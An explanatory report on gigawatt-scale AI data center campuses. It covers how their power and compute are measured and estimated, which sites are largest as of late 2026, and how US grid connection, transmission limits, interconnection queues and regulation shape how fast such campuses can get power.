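# Gigawatt-scale AI campuses and the limits on how much compute one site can hold

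## What is a gigawatt AI campus, and how large are the biggest ones?

A gigawatt AI campus is a group of neighboring data center buildings with a shared owner or operator that can together draw about one gigawatt (GW) of electricity, nearly all of it to run and cool the chips that train and operate AI models. A gigawatt is a thousand megawatts (MW), roughly the output of one large nuclear reactor. At the end of November 2026, two campuses, both in the United States, had more than a gigawatt of capacity for their computers alone. Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, belongs to SpaceXAI (formerly xAI, now part of Elon Musk's SpaceX), and New Carlisle in Indiana houses Amazon-owned chips used by the AI company Anthropic. These capacities are estimates by Epoch AI, a non-profit research institute that tracks 99 AI data centers through satellite images, permits and company statements.

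Epoch AI counts buildings as one site when they are near each other and share a hardware owner or facility operator. Its rule of thumb is that they should be less than 10 km apart, but it sets no hard limit. The buildings need not share a network, so a site's total capacity may be split among several computers. Meta's Prometheus site in New Albany, Ohio, is about as dispersed and varied as a site can be under this definition. According to Epoch AI's *Meta Prometheus*, it includes weatherproof tents, rented halls and conventional buildings spread along the length of a business park.

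Firms have several reasons to put so much computing power on one site. Chips that work on the same model exchange data constantly, and signal travel time limits how fast a large cluster can run. Microsoft packed the chips at its Fairwater campus near Atlanta densely for this reason, Converge Digest reported, on a single flat network that can join hundreds of thousands of Nvidia chips. A network that spans several sites also has more points where it can fail during a training run. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, a single 5 GW site needs regulatory approval in one place, while five 1 GW sites would need it in five, and the single site might be cheaper to build. Buildings on one campus can also share substations, maintenance crews and spare parts. However, one location may not have enough electricity. Microsoft spread its Fairwater sites over several regions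 to get enough of it, SiliconANGLE (2025) reported, and links the Atlanta campus to one in Wisconsin about 700 miles away.

### Why the unit is the watt

Electrical power is a better measure of an AI data center's size than floor area or chip count. Floor area is a poor guide because the equipment uses so much power in so little space. Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, a standard rack, is a little over two meters tall and covers about half a square meter of floor. Its 72 graphics processing units (GPUs, the chips that do most AI work) use over 100 kilowatts, enough for a hundred American homes. Racks in data centers that do other work commonly use about 10 kilowatts, according to Epoch AI. Chip count is not much better than floor area, since a chip of one make or year may do several times the work of another. An owner can also install new chips in a building every few years, but the substation, cooling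 plant and utility contract limit how much power any generation of chips can use there.

Power also affects where developers build. Epoch AI argues that they choose states such as Texas because natural gas is abundant and regulation is lighter there, and that distance from users matters little. A signal takes about 12.5 milliseconds to travel from Texas to New York, while a model takes something like ten seconds to write a thousand-word answer.

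Cost scales with power too. Epoch AI's *Methodology* puts it at $38 billion per gigawatt of computing hardware, with $26 billion for servers and network equipment and $12 billion for buildings, land and utility works. Epoch applies the same rate to every site whatever chips it holds, so its cost figure for a campus is its power figure multiplied by that rate.

### From the grid to the chip

A site's "power" can mean several quantities, which differ enough that the same campus could be described as 0.8 GW or 1.2 GW. They are easiest to understand by starting at the chip and working outward.

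Each AI chip has a thermal design power, roughly the most it can draw for a sustained period. The ordinary processors, memory and networking in its server also draw power, and Epoch AI adds another 14% for computing equipment outside the AI servers. The total is **IT power**, the electrical capacity that the computing hardware alone needs. **Facility power** also includes cooling and electrical losses. According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, it is about twice the combined thermal design power of the site's chips.

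The first cluster at Colossus 2, for example, has about 110,000 GB200 processors and 210 MW of "compute power", according to SpaceX's S-1, the filing US companies make before they sell shares to the public. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*, a profile of the site, takes that phrase to mean the power of the GPU servers. Multiplying 210 MW by 1.14 gives 239 MW of IT power. If cooling and losses add another 40%, the cluster needs about 335 MW from its power supply, or 3 kilowatts per chip.

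That last multiplier is **power usage effectiveness (PUE)**, facility power divided by IT power. A PUE of 1.2 means the facility uses 20% more power than its computers do. PUE is usually an average, calculated by dividing the facility's total energy use over some period by the energy its IT equipment used. Google reached 1.09 across its data centers in 2025. Epoch needs the ratio of power capacities instead, which it calls peak PUE. This is somewhat higher because cooling uses the most power on hot summer days. Unless it has better evidence for a site, Epoch assumes 1.2 for hyperscalers (large cloud companies, such as Google and Amazon) and 1.4 for everyone else.

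Stargate Abilene, the Texas campus where OpenAI uses chips that Oracle owns, is a gigawatt campus by facility power but not by IT power, the measure Epoch uses for its rankings. Each of its eight buildings has about 103 MW of IT power and needs about 147 MW of facility power, for totals of 824 MW and 1,176 MW. Companies often don't specify which measure they are using. When Oracle posted in April 2026 that 200 MW was operational at Abilene, Epoch read the figure as IT power, equivalent to about 300 MW of facility power.

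IT power and facility power are both **capacities**, the most power a site can take. A site's **draw** is the power it takes at a given moment. According to Epoch AI, idle time and maintenance keep average consumption at AI data centers to between 60 and 80% of capacity. If Abilene is typical, it uses 700 to 940 MW on average. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* gives San Diego's average as about 800 MW, so the common comparison with a mid-sized city is accurate if both figures are averages. A utility still has to plan for the site's full capacity.

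None of this measures computing. For that Epoch uses the **H100-equivalent (H100e)**, after the Nvidia H100 chip. It takes a chip's peak rate of 8-bit arithmetic from the maker's data sheet, multiplies by the number of chips, and divides by the H100's rate:

H100e = number of chips × operations per second per chip ÷ (1.979 × 10<sup>15</sup>)

Nvidia's data sheets normally give a rate "with sparsity", which is double the rate that applies to most work, so Epoch halves it. Google's TPUv7 chip equals about 2.3 H100e, and the 110,000 processors in the first Colossus 2 cluster equal 278,000, or roughly 2.5 each. The measure covers only arithmetic, leaving out memory, network speed, and how well the software keeps the chips busy, any of which can hold a real workload far below the peak. Epoch chose 8-bit floating-point numbers because, to its knowledge, most leading training runs use them. Answering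 users is more likely to involve a 4-bit format, so the measure fits training better.

With these definitions one can follow a grid connection all the way to computing capacity. Take 1 GW of facility power, a PUE of 1.2, and the chips at Colossus 2, which has 1,475,000 H100e on 1,246 MW of IT power, or about 1,180 per megawatt:

- 1,000 MW ÷ 1.2 = 833 MW of IT power
- 833 MW × 1,180 H100e per MW ≈ 980,000 H100e

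A gigawatt from the grid thus supports a little under a million H100e, at a capital cost of about $32 billion by Epoch's rate. With a PUE of 1.4, the same gigawatt would leave 714 MW for computers instead of 833 MW, enough for about 840,000 H100e. The choice of chips matters more. The 833 MW would support only 660,000 H100e at New Carlisle's ratio of 790 per megawatt, but nearly 1.7 million at the ratio of about 2,000 per megawatt that Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* projects for that campus in 2028.

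### The five largest sites

The table gives Epoch AI's figures for the end of November 2026. "Owner" means the owner of the chips, who may rent the buildings. Microsoft, for example, rents Fairwater Atlanta, which the developer QTS built.

| Site | Owner | User | IT power (MW) | H100e | H100e per MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Memphis, Tennessee | SpaceXAI | SpaceXAI, Anthropic, Cursor | 1,246 | 1,475,000 | 1,180 |
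| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon | Anthropic | 1,037 | 818,000 | 790 |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | Oracle | OpenAI | 824 | 1,019,000 | 1,240 |
| Prometheus, New Albany, Ohio | Meta | Meta | 676 | 770,000 | 1,140 |
| Fairwater Atlanta, Georgia | Microsoft | OpenAI, Microsoft (both likely) | 636 | 769,000 | 1,210 |

The order at the top changed only days ago. From 6 November until at least 27 November, Epoch AI ranked New Carlisle first and Colossus 2 second, with 946 MW. By 30 November it had raised its figure for Colossus 2 by 300 MW. On 1 December, The Nashville Focal reported in *Musk's Colossus 2 AI Data Center Now Drawing Power From TVA Grid* (2026) that the campus had connected to the grid of the Tennessee Valley Authority, the region's public utility, adding nearly a gigawatt of demand. A change of leader is not unusual, since the record for single-site compute has doubled every seven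 months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. No Chinese site comes near the list. Cottier and Bye (2026) estimate in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* that Huawei's Horinger campus, one of the largest in China by computing capacity, has less than a tenth of the capacity of Colossus 2.

Ranked by compute, Abilene moves up to second place and New Carlisle drops to third. New Carlisle has a quarter more power, but its chips, Amazon's own Trainium2, deliver less compute per watt than Abilene's Nvidia B200s and B300s. Amazon's cloud chief said in October 2025 that about 500,000 Trainium2 chips were running at New Carlisle, and Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* puts the buildings there at the time at 300,000 H100e on 398 MW. That is 0.6 H100e and 0.8 kilowatts per chip. A GB200 processor at Colossus 2 uses about 2.2 kilowatts of IT power, nearly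 three times as much, but does four times the arithmetic. Older chips also deliver less compute per megawatt. Colossus 1, SpaceXAI's older Memphis site, still has many H100 and H200 chips, and Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* gives it 276,000 H100e on 340 MW, or about 810 per megawatt. Amazon's next generation of chips, Trainium3, will narrow the gap. Epoch projects about 1,050 H100e per megawatt for the 14 buildings that Amazon plans to add at New Carlisle by 2028.

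Prometheus's fourth place in the table is uncertain. Its 676 MW is a projection for 30 November, which assumes that two gas power plants beside the campus, Socrates South and Socrates North, came fully into service on schedule. The most recent observation, on 31 August, was 471 MW and 536,000 H100e, which would put Prometheus behind Fairwater Atlanta and just behind DayOne Nusajaya in Malaysia (473 MW). The last quarter of Abilene's capacity is also inferred. Oracle confirmed 618 MW in September, when it had delivered six of the eight buildings to OpenAI. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* counts the final two as operational from 1 November because earlier buildings took about seven months to go from a similar stage to operation.

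### How Epoch AI arrives at its numbers

Owners seldom publish the size of their sites, so most of these figures are estimates. Epoch's analysts learn of a project from news reports, company announcements or other databases, then look for it in satellite images. Unlike warehouses and factories, AI data centers combine large cooling units outside the walls or on the roof, rows of backup diesel generators, and a nearby substation. The analysts can tell when land was cleared from free low-resolution images, but to count the fans on a cooling unit they buy images with a resolution of 30 cm or better.

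The fans matter because nearly all the electricity a computer uses becomes heat, and the cooling equipment has to be big enough to remove it. Epoch fitted a statistical model to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products to predict a unit's cooling capacity from its type, its floor area, and the number and diameter of its fans. To estimate IT power, Epoch multiplies that capacity by the number of units and divides by a factor that accounts for heat from power supplies and lighting. Epoch checked the model against a permit for a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, with seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. The model estimated a total cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. The permit listed a water flow of 144,480 gallons a minute, or about 212 MW using the industry's standard conversion.

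Air quality permits are a second source of evidence about a facility's power. A data center normally needs one because its backup generators pollute, and the application lists the number and size of the generators. Their total capacity used to be a fair proxy for facility power because owners sized their backup for the whole site's peak load. Epoch warns that this is less and less true of the largest campuses.

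A known chip count is the best evidence. The analysts multiply it by the server power per chip and by 1.14, as in the Colossus 2 example above. SpaceX's filing described three batches of chips at that site, with 210, 220 and over 400 MW of server power. These total about 830 MW, and multiplying by 1.14 gives the 946 MW of IT power that Epoch listed from June. Epoch's other methods gave somewhat lower figures. The cooling equipment in the June image could support about 850 MW of IT power, and the gas turbines could support about 900 MW. For Abilene, Epoch had six estimates of facility power per building, ranging from 139 to 190 MW, and settled on 147 MW.

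According to Epoch's own analysis, its estimates of IT power fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. That gives a range of 890 to 1,740 MW for Colossus 2 and 740 to 1,450 MW for New Carlisle. The ranges overlap so much that the order of the top two by power is a best guess. The factor of 1.4 probably overstates the uncertainty about Abilene, where Oracle has confirmed the numbers for six buildings. New Carlisle is harder to estimate because Amazon cools it with outside air and no external cooling plant. With no fans to count, Epoch has to rely on filings, press reports and the efficiency of the chips. Colossus 2's lead in compute is much more certain, at 1.4 times Abilene's total and 1.8 times New Carlisle's.

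The method has produced some large mistakes. When the analysts first assessed Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin, they mistook its air-cooled condensers for evaporative cooling towers and got 1.5 GW, an impossible figure for a building of that size. In April 2026, they cut the planned compute of Prometheus from 1.2 million to 1.0 million H100e after an industry expert told them that some of the buildings they had counted were not for AI, according to Epoch AI's *Changelog*. Smaller revisions, such as the October change in Abilene's final size from 843 to 824 MW reported in Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates*, are well within the stated error.

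Epoch estimates that its database covers 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% confidence interval from 30% to 79%. Most of the rest is probably in smaller sites, since a gigawatt campus is hard to hide from a satellite. But coverage is thinner outside the United States, so "largest" in this section means "largest known".

### Announced, under construction, operating

Headlines about AI campuses mostly report announcements, and an announced gigawatt may be years from computing anything. Meta's Hyperion in Holly Ridge, Louisiana, has the widest gap of any site discussed so far. In Louisiana Economic Development's *Meta Commits More Than $50 Billion for North Louisiana Project*, the state's development agency and Meta gave its planned size as 5 GW of IT capacity. Epoch AI's *Meta Hyperion*, updated on 27 November 2026, has these figures for the same campus:

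| Status | IT power |
|---|---|
| Operating, November 2026 | 0 MW |
| Projected for the end of 2028 | 1,117 MW |
| Projected for the end of 2029 | 2,064 MW |
| Announced | 5,000 MW |

The operating capacity is zero because Epoch counts capacity only when it believes the chips are installed and have power. Satellite images from September showed three complete buildings with nearly all their cooling equipment in place, five more at various stages, and the outline of a ninth. Epoch expects all nine to be operating by the end of 2028, when the utility Entergy Louisiana plans to have two gas plants with a combined 1,508 MW running next door. Dividing 1,508 by 1,117 gives 1.35, a plausible peak PUE, so Epoch appears to have estimated this phase's capacity from its power supply. The second step, to 2,064 MW, depends on another gas plant in 2029.

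Beyond that point, the 5 GW figure is based on intentions. Epoch includes planned capacity only once construction has begun and completion looks likely, so in practice its figures extend only two or three years ahead. Its lower figure therefore doesn't imply that Meta will stop at 2 GW. However, the announced spending seems too low for the announced size. At Epoch's rate of $38 billion per gigawatt, 5 GW with chips would cost $190 billion, and even the 2,064 MW would cost $78 billion. The announced "more than $50 billion" is closer to the cost of 5 GW of buildings and utility works without the computers, about $60 billion. It may cover only those, but this is a guess, because Louisiana Economic Development did not break the sum down.

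Projects can shrink, fall behind schedule or grow after construction begins. OpenAI pulled out of a planned expansion at Abilene, according to Epoch AI's survey of the Stargate sites. The developer Crusoe cut its Goodnight campus in Texas from seven buildings to perhaps three or four, and Microsoft paused the second phase of Fairwater Wisconsin in January 2025. Musk announced two more data centers for SpaceXAI's site in Southaven, Mississippi, in the autumn of 2026, according to Harress (2026), in *Two more SpaceXAI data centers planned for Southaven*. For now, those two should be counted only as announced.

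Fairwater Wisconsin is the largest of the projects that Epoch considers likely to finish. It had 369 MW of IT power in operation in July 2026 and is projected to have 2,263 MW in the second quarter of 2028. Hyperion follows with 2,064 MW, then New Carlisle with 1,925 MW, OpenAI's Stargate campus in New Mexico with 1,750 MW, and Colossus 2 with 1,531 MW. At a peak PUE between 1.2 and 1.4, the Wisconsin campus would need 2.7 to 3.2 GW of supply at its projected capacity.

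## How long does it take to get a gigawatt from the US grid?

A new gigawatt campus in the United States usually waits three to seven years for firm service, meaning power that the utility guarantees except in emergencies. Some sites connect much sooner because nearby lines have spare capacity. Colossus 2 had connected to the Tennessee Valley Authority's grid by 1 December 2026, about 21 months after its owner bought the site. Dominion Energy, which serves the dense cluster of data centers in northern Virginia, told developers in 2024 that a site needing more than 100 MW could wait up to seven years. Studies and contracts take a year or two of the typical wait, and building substations, lines and power plants takes the rest.

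### From request to energization

A developer applies for power to the local utility, which in many states also owns the high-voltage lines. In much of the country, a regional grid operator plans the wider network and runs the wholesale power market. PJM Interconnection does this for 67 million people from New Jersey to Illinois, the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) for most of Texas, and the Southwest Power Pool (SPP) for the plains states. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) must approve the rules of PJM and SPP, but it has little authority over ERCOT because the Texas grid is almost separate from the others.

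The application gives the campus's location, its peak demand, and a schedule for reaching that peak. Fees are small. SPP charges $10,000 plus a $100,000 deposit for the main study, and another $200,000 if the load needs a detailed simulation of fast electrical disturbances, according to FERC's *Order Instituting Proceeding Under Section 206 of the Federal Power Act* (2026).

The utility or grid operator then carries out a **load study**. Engineers add the campus to a computer model of the grid and simulate the hours of the year when the grid is most strained. They remove each line, transformer and generator in turn to see whether the remaining equipment would overload or the voltage would fall too far. SPP aims to finish the study in 90 days. In PJM, the owners of the lines do much of this work under their own procedures, and FERC found no study requirements specific to large loads in PJM's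 tariff, its federally approved rulebook. PJM now proposes a single one-year review of new loads and new power plants (Howland, 2026, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*).

The study lists the upgrades, with their costs and construction times. In PJM, who pays for them depends on how the campus buys its power. A customer that requests its own transmission service must pay for every upgrade the grid would not otherwise need. But most data centers are retail customers of a utility, which plans the upgrades as local projects and spreads the cost across all the customers in its zone. PJM checks only that these projects do not harm the wider grid.

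Transmission costs matter more to households than to AI companies. Buckeye, an Ohio power cooperative, told FERC that about 10 GW of load growth in Dominion's zone had led to roughly $12 billion of transmission investment across PJM. That is about $1.2 billion per gigawatt, or 3 to 4% of Epoch AI's estimate of the cost of a gigawatt campus.

Before it builds anything, the utility wants a contract that protects it if the campus never fills up. In July 2025, Ohio regulators approved strict terms for the utility AEP Ohio, whose new data center customers must pay for at least 85% of the power they sign up for, even if they use less, for up to 12 years. A utility may also need its state regulator's permission to build new lines and power plants.

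Once the substation and lines are ready, the utility tests the protective equipment, meters and communication links, then energizes the site. SPP also requires a way to disconnect a large load remotely, and it limits changes in demand to 20 MW a minute. At that rate, a gigawatt campus needs 50 minutes to go from zero to full power. Reaching full power for the first time takes far longer because the chips arrive building by building. ERCOT's *Large Load Interconnection Status Update* (2026) has a separate category for projects that are approved to energize but not yet operating.

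| Step | Rough duration | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Load study | 3 to 12 months | SPP's 90-day target; PJM's proposed one-year review |
| State approval of plants and lines | 10 months | Hyperion, 2024 to 2025 |
| Delivery of a large transformer | 2.5 years | US average in mid-2025 |
| New gas plant, after approval | Over 3 years | Hyperion's first two plants |
| New long-distance line, after approval | 5 years | Texas's first 765 kV lines, due in 2030 |

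The steps overlap, so the total time is less than the sum of the time each step takes. For example, a utility can order transformers while it is still negotiating the contract if the developer agrees to cover the cost of canceling the order.

### How much power can lines deliver to one place?

The number of lines a campus needs depends mostly on their voltage. A high-voltage line has an electric field between its conductors, which tends to raise the voltage along the line, and a magnetic field around them, which tends to lower it as the current grows. At one particular level of power the two effects cancel, and the voltage is the same at both ends. Engineers call this level the line's **surge impedance loading (SIL)**:

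SIL = V² ÷ Z

V is the voltage between conductors in kilovolts, Z is the line's surge impedance in ohms, and the result is in megawatts. Surge impedance depends on the size and spacing of the conductors, and hardly at all on the line's length. For a typical 345 kV line it is about 285 ohms, so the SIL is 345² ÷ 285, or 418 MW. The table also gives a rough limit for a 100-mile line, which I explain below.

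| Line voltage | Typical surge impedance | SIL | Rough limit at 100 miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 345 kV | 285 ohms | 418 MW | 840 MW |
| 500 kV | 250 ohms | 1,000 MW | 2,000 MW |
| 765 kV | 257 ohms | 2,277 MW | 4,550 MW |

Since SIL grows with the square of the voltage, one 765 kV line can do the work of more than five 345 kV lines.

A line can carry more or less than its SIL, depending on its length. Since the 1950s, planners have used a rule of thumb called the St. Clair curve, which puts the practical limit at about the SIL for a 300-mile line, twice the SIL at 100 miles, and three times at 50 miles. On shorter lines the limit is usually heat, which makes the conductors sag and can damage equipment at either end.

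A gigawatt campus can't rely on a single line, however strong, because planners have to assume that any line may fail. The remaining lines must be able to carry the whole load. The minimum number is therefore the load divided by the capacity of one line, rounded up, plus one spare. With 345 kV lines 100 miles long, a 1 GW campus needs two lines to carry its load and a third in case one fails. The same calculation gives these numbers for larger sites:

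| Facility power | 345 kV lines | 500 kV lines | 765 kV lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 GW | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 GW (about the size planned for Fairwater Wisconsin) | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| 6.75 GW (Hyperion at its announced 5 GW of IT power) | 10 | 5 | 3 |

Real sites can need more lines than this, because other customers use the same network and power doesn't divide evenly between parallel lines. Planners also have to consider one line failing while another is out for maintenance. But equipment that supports the voltage can raise the limit of a long line, and a power plant next to the campus reduces the amount of power that has to come from far away. National reliability standards allow a utility to feed a customer through one line and let that customer lose power if the line fails. With a gigawatt campus, one lightning strike could then remove a gigawatt of demand from the grid at once, which is dangerous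 in itself.

Transformers at the campus reduce the voltage to a level the buildings can use, often 34.5 kV. A gigawatt substation might have four 300 megavolt-ampere transformers (roughly 300 MW each) and a fifth as a spare. Manufacturers build them to order, and few factories can make them. The consultancy Wood Mackenzie put the average wait at 128 weeks in mid-2025, and at 144 weeks for the transformers that connect power plants to the grid. High-voltage circuit breakers, which cut off a line when it develops a fault, have had waits of up to about three years. A large utility can shorten these waits by reserving factory slots before it knows which customer will need the equipment.

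### Power plants, wires and places in line

A data center may wait for a connection because the grid lacks enough power plants, lines that reach the campus, or engineers free to study the request. People often call any such delay a power shortage, even when the grid has plenty of power plants.

PJM is short of generation. It holds auctions in which power plants commit to being available in a future year and customers can commit to cutting their use. The July 2026 auction, for the year starting in June 2028, left PJM 6,831 MW short of what it needs to keep expected supply shortfalls to one event in ten years, according to PJM (2026). The previous auction fell about 6,500 MW short and was the first to leave the region as a whole below the requirement. PJM still expects reserves of 14.7%, so blackouts are not certain, but it has less room for bad weather and broken plants.

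Only 525 MW of new plants and upgrades to existing ones cleared the July auction. The price reached its cap of $325 per megawatt per day. PJM officials said it would have been $554.72 without the cap, according to New Project Media's *PJM auction hits price cap, clears 6.8 GW short of reliability requirement*. A gigawatt of capacity would cost $119 million a year at the capped price and $202 million at the uncapped one. Both are small compared with the cost of a campus, which is over $30 billion, so AI companies would probably pay much more for capacity if they could get it sooner. The cap exists to protect the auction's other buyers.

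Some companies therefore make their own deals. *FERC Told PJM You Cannot Curtail Your Way Out of a Shortage* (Gayed, 2026) reported that in October 2026 Google agreed to a 20-year deal for 890 MW of new output from upgrades at 11 of Constellation's nuclear reactors. Constellation will invest more than $4.3 billion and should complete the last upgrades by the end of 2032, so even a deal that uses existing reactors will take about six years to deliver less than a gigawatt.

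A **transmission** shortage is more local. Northern Virginia is part of PJM and can draw on the same power plants as Ohio, but a new campus there still has to wait for transmission lines. New power plants in Illinois would do little to shorten that wait. Lines can also limit how much power leaves a region, as in west Texas, where the wind often produces more electricity than the lines can carry to the cities.

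In ERCOT, the most visible shortage has been of places in the study queue. Its old process, which examined each large load separately, suited a workload of 40 to 50 projects, but 225 new requests arrived in 2025, according to ABC13's *As data centers seek to tap Texas' energy* (2026). Separate studies work badly when many projects need the same lines, because each study must assume which other projects will go ahead, and a change to any of them may force engineers to start again. ERCOT's answer is to study projects in batches and divide the available transmission capacity among the projects in each batch. It calls the first batch Batch Zero.

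### How many of the requests are real?

The Texas queue has grown too fast for all of it to be real. It grew from 63 GW at the end of 2024 to about 226 GW in November 2025, according to Latitude Media's *ERCOT’s large load queue has nearly quadrupled in a single year*. In 2026 ERCOT was tracking more than 438 GW, nearly 89% of it from data centers. In August, Governor Greg Abbott put the figure at about 474 GW, the law firm Pillsbury reported. The highest demand ERCOT has ever met is about 85.5 GW, and Texas added only about 23 GW of generating capacity between 2024 and 2025.

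Developers have reasons to request more power than they need. They can apply to several utilities for the same project and build wherever they get power first. They may also apply before they have bought the land or found a tenant, because a place in the queue makes a site easier to sell. The fees do little to stop this. FERC found that SPP's study deposits would discourage speculative requests, but they total at most about $300,000 for the main study, which is trivial for a developer planning a gigawatt campus.

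No grid operator knows how much of its queue is speculative, and ERCOT officials have warned that the total size of theirs means much less than it appears to, according to New Project Media's *ERCOT large-load requests climb to 438 GW*. The best evidence is how much capacity remains once developers have to commit. AEP Ohio had more than 30 GW of data center requests before it introduced a strict tariff and 13 GW afterwards. In Texas, the queue holds 438 GW, but developers submitted only about 205 GW for Batch Zero, according to a lawyer at Bracewell (2026). More than half of the capacity dropped out in both cases. Some of the missing Texas projects may be real ones that were not ready, but the 205 GW probably also includes many that will never be built.

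Projects that do connect often use less power than they requested. ERCOT found in 2025 that data centers' peak demand had been about half of what they had requested, and reduced its forecast to match. By March 2026, it had approved 9.0 GW of large loads to energize and observed 3.9 GW in operation, according to LLI Radar's *ERCOT · Large-load interconnection · the public record*, an independent tally of ERCOT's reports. Part of this gap comes from campuses that are still filling up.

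PJM doesn't publish a single queue for large loads, so its forecast is a better guide. In 2025 it expected peak demand to rise by 32 GW between 2024 and 2030, with data centers responsible for 30 GW. It has since cut the 2030 figure by 875 MW. Individual utilities' forecasts can change much more. ComEd, which serves the Chicago area, added 6 GW to its expected long-term growth in one year. In the autumn of 2026, utilities in PJM cut their forecasts for large loads. *PJM’s revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks* (Howland, 2026) cites analysts at the bank Jefferies, who said that, as a result, PJM might need to buy only 630 MW of new capacity in an emergency purchase it had planned at 6,800 MW. A tenfold change in a few months suggests that the size of PJM's generation shortage is still uncertain.

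### The rules in late 2026

Regulators changed many of the rules for large loads in 2025 and 2026, but several of the changes that drew the most attention are not in force:

| Rule | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Texas Senate Bill 6 | Law since June 2025 |
| ERCOT's batch studies | Texas's regulator approved them in June 2026; Batch Zero has been on hold since August |
| SPP's large-load studies and interruptible service | In force; FERC accepted them in January and June 2026 |
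| PJM's new services for co-located loads | FERC set certain terms in June 2026 and ordered further revisions |
| PJM's plan to cut off new loads without new capacity first | FERC rejected it on 9 October 2026 |
| PJM's emergency purchase of capacity | FERC accepted it but suspended it until 28 February 2027 |
| Large-load reforms in the six regional grids under FERC | Operators filed proposals on 16 November 2026 |

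In Texas, Senate Bill 6 covers loads of 75 MW or more. A developer must pay at least $100,000 for the initial study and disclose whether it has made a similar request elsewhere in the state. Sites that connect after 2025 must let the utility cut their supply in an emergency if it would otherwise have to black out other customers. This requirement applies only in emergencies, so it is not interruptible service as defined earlier. According to ERCOT (2026), a related rule means that forecasts after 2026 will count only large loads with a signed interconnection agreement that meets the state's standards. If this works, the forecasts should become much smaller and more believable.

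On 3 August 2026, Abbott ordered an audit of every data center project in the queue before any more could move forward. ERCOT paused Batch Zero the same day. It told regulators it aimed to file its audit report on 10 December, Utility Dive reported. The Batch Zero study results were due by 9 April 2027, but in August ERCOT didn't know whether the audit would delay them. A developer who wants a gigawatt in Texas therefore has no firm date for either the study results or a grid connection.

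**Federal rules.** In June 2026, FERC ordered the six regional grid operators it regulates to defend their rules for large loads or propose better ones. It gave them 60 days but allowed them to ask for up to 90 more (Troutman Energy Report, *FERC Orders Regional Grid Operators to Justify or Reform Tariff Provisions*, 2026). The operators filed their proposals on 16 November, about 150 days after the order. The proposals cover flexible loads, customers that bring their own capacity, clearer costs, and PJM's one-year study.

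FERC claims exclusive authority over interstate transmission service, including the studies that determine which upgrades a large load needs, but states still control retail sales, decide which companies can sell electricity, and approve data center sites. FERC rejected PJM's main plan because it intruded on the states' authority over retail service. Starting in June 2027, PJM would have cut off new data centers of 50 MW or more before other customers when power was short, unless they had arranged for new capacity. FERC objected that PJM would "dictate which retail customers taking retail service will be curtailed", as Gayed quoted the decision. It kept only the 50 MW definition of a large load and a registry of such loads. PJM can try again, but it may need the states to decide which retail customers are cut off.

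A co-located campus connects on the power plant's side of the plant's grid connection, so it can use the plant's output directly. It may still want grid power when the plant is down. In December 2025, FERC told PJM to create new services for co-located campuses. A campus can reserve a fixed amount of firm grid power and rely on the plant for the rest, or take grid power only when there is some to spare. It can also use an interruptible service while it waits for the upgrades needed for full firm service. Previously, a large data center that wanted full service had to wait for all the upgrades before it could connect, according to the law firm Foley's *FERC Opens New Paths for Co-Located Loads in PJM*.

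SPP offers a similar arrangement to large loads that are not beside a power plant. They can connect early if they accept interruptions, but can stay on these terms for no more than seven years. FERC approved the time limit as a way to push customers to build or buy what they need for firm service.

### Would flexible campuses get power sooner?

The case for interruptible service is that grids are built for a few very hot or cold days and have spare capacity for most of the year. In *Rethinking Load Growth* (2025), Tyler Norris and colleagues at Duke University estimated how much new demand could use this spare capacity. They used hourly demand data from 2016 to 2024 for 22 regions that together account for about 95% of US peak demand. They treated each region's summer and winter peaks as the most its grid could serve. Then they added a constant new load and calculated how much of it would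 have to switch off to keep total demand below those peaks.

| Share of the new load's yearly energy cut | New load the grids could serve | Hours a year with some cut | Equivalent hours of full shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 76 GW | 85 | 22 |
| 0.5% | 98 GW | 177 | 44 |
| 1% | 126 GW | 366 | 88 |

The last column is the percentage multiplied by the 8,760 hours in a year. Its values are lower than those in the third column because most cuts would be partial. At the 0.25% level, the average cut would remove about a quarter of the new load and last 1.7 hours. A campus could handle that by slowing its chips, moving work elsewhere, or using backup generators and batteries.

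Accepting these cuts looks worthwhile for the owner. Waiting a year for firm service means losing 8,760 hours of computing, and cuts of 22 hours a year would take about four centuries to add up to that. The loss from cuts looks even smaller because AI data centers use well under their full capacity on average. However, cuts could come at bad times, and a company that sells computing to others may have promised them near-continuous service.

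The study tests whether a region has enough generation but does not model transmission lines. A region could have 10 GW to spare on an April night while the lines into one particular county are full. The 76 GW is therefore a national total for loads placed where the lines have room, and it can't be used to judge whether any particular site could take a gigawatt. Norris and colleagues also assumed that a grid able to meet its peak in August can serve the same demand in April, when many power plants shut down for maintenance. They acknowledged these limits and did not claim that flexibility removes the need for new plants or lines.

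Flexibility can help with local wires too, but the terms would have to be different. Suppose three 345 kV lines supply a campus, as in the example above. If the campus agreed to shed part of its load within seconds of a line failing, the utility could let it use capacity that would otherwise have to stay in reserve. The cut could come at any time of year and without warning, which is harder for a data center than reducing its use on a hot afternoon that was forecast in advance.

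Some operators of AI data centers have accepted limited interruptions. In August 2025, Google signed agreements with Indiana Michigan Power and the Tennessee Valley Authority to reduce the power it uses for machine learning when their grids are under strain. In a test in Phoenix the same year, the startup Emerald AI cut the power use of a cluster of 256 GPUs by 25% for three hours while keeping the work within agreed performance limits. That cluster was thousands of times smaller than a gigawatt campus, and Google's agreements cover only part of its demand, so neither is an example of a gigawatt campus taking its whole supply on interruptible terms. SPP's service and PJM's interim one are new and have had little time to attract such a customer.

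### Hyperion

Meta's Hyperion campus in Louisiana is an example of a utility building almost everything for a single customer. Entergy Louisiana owns both power plants and lines, unlike most utilities in PJM, so Meta could negotiate for both with one company. Rural Richland Parish, where the campus stands, had far too little generation and transmission for it.

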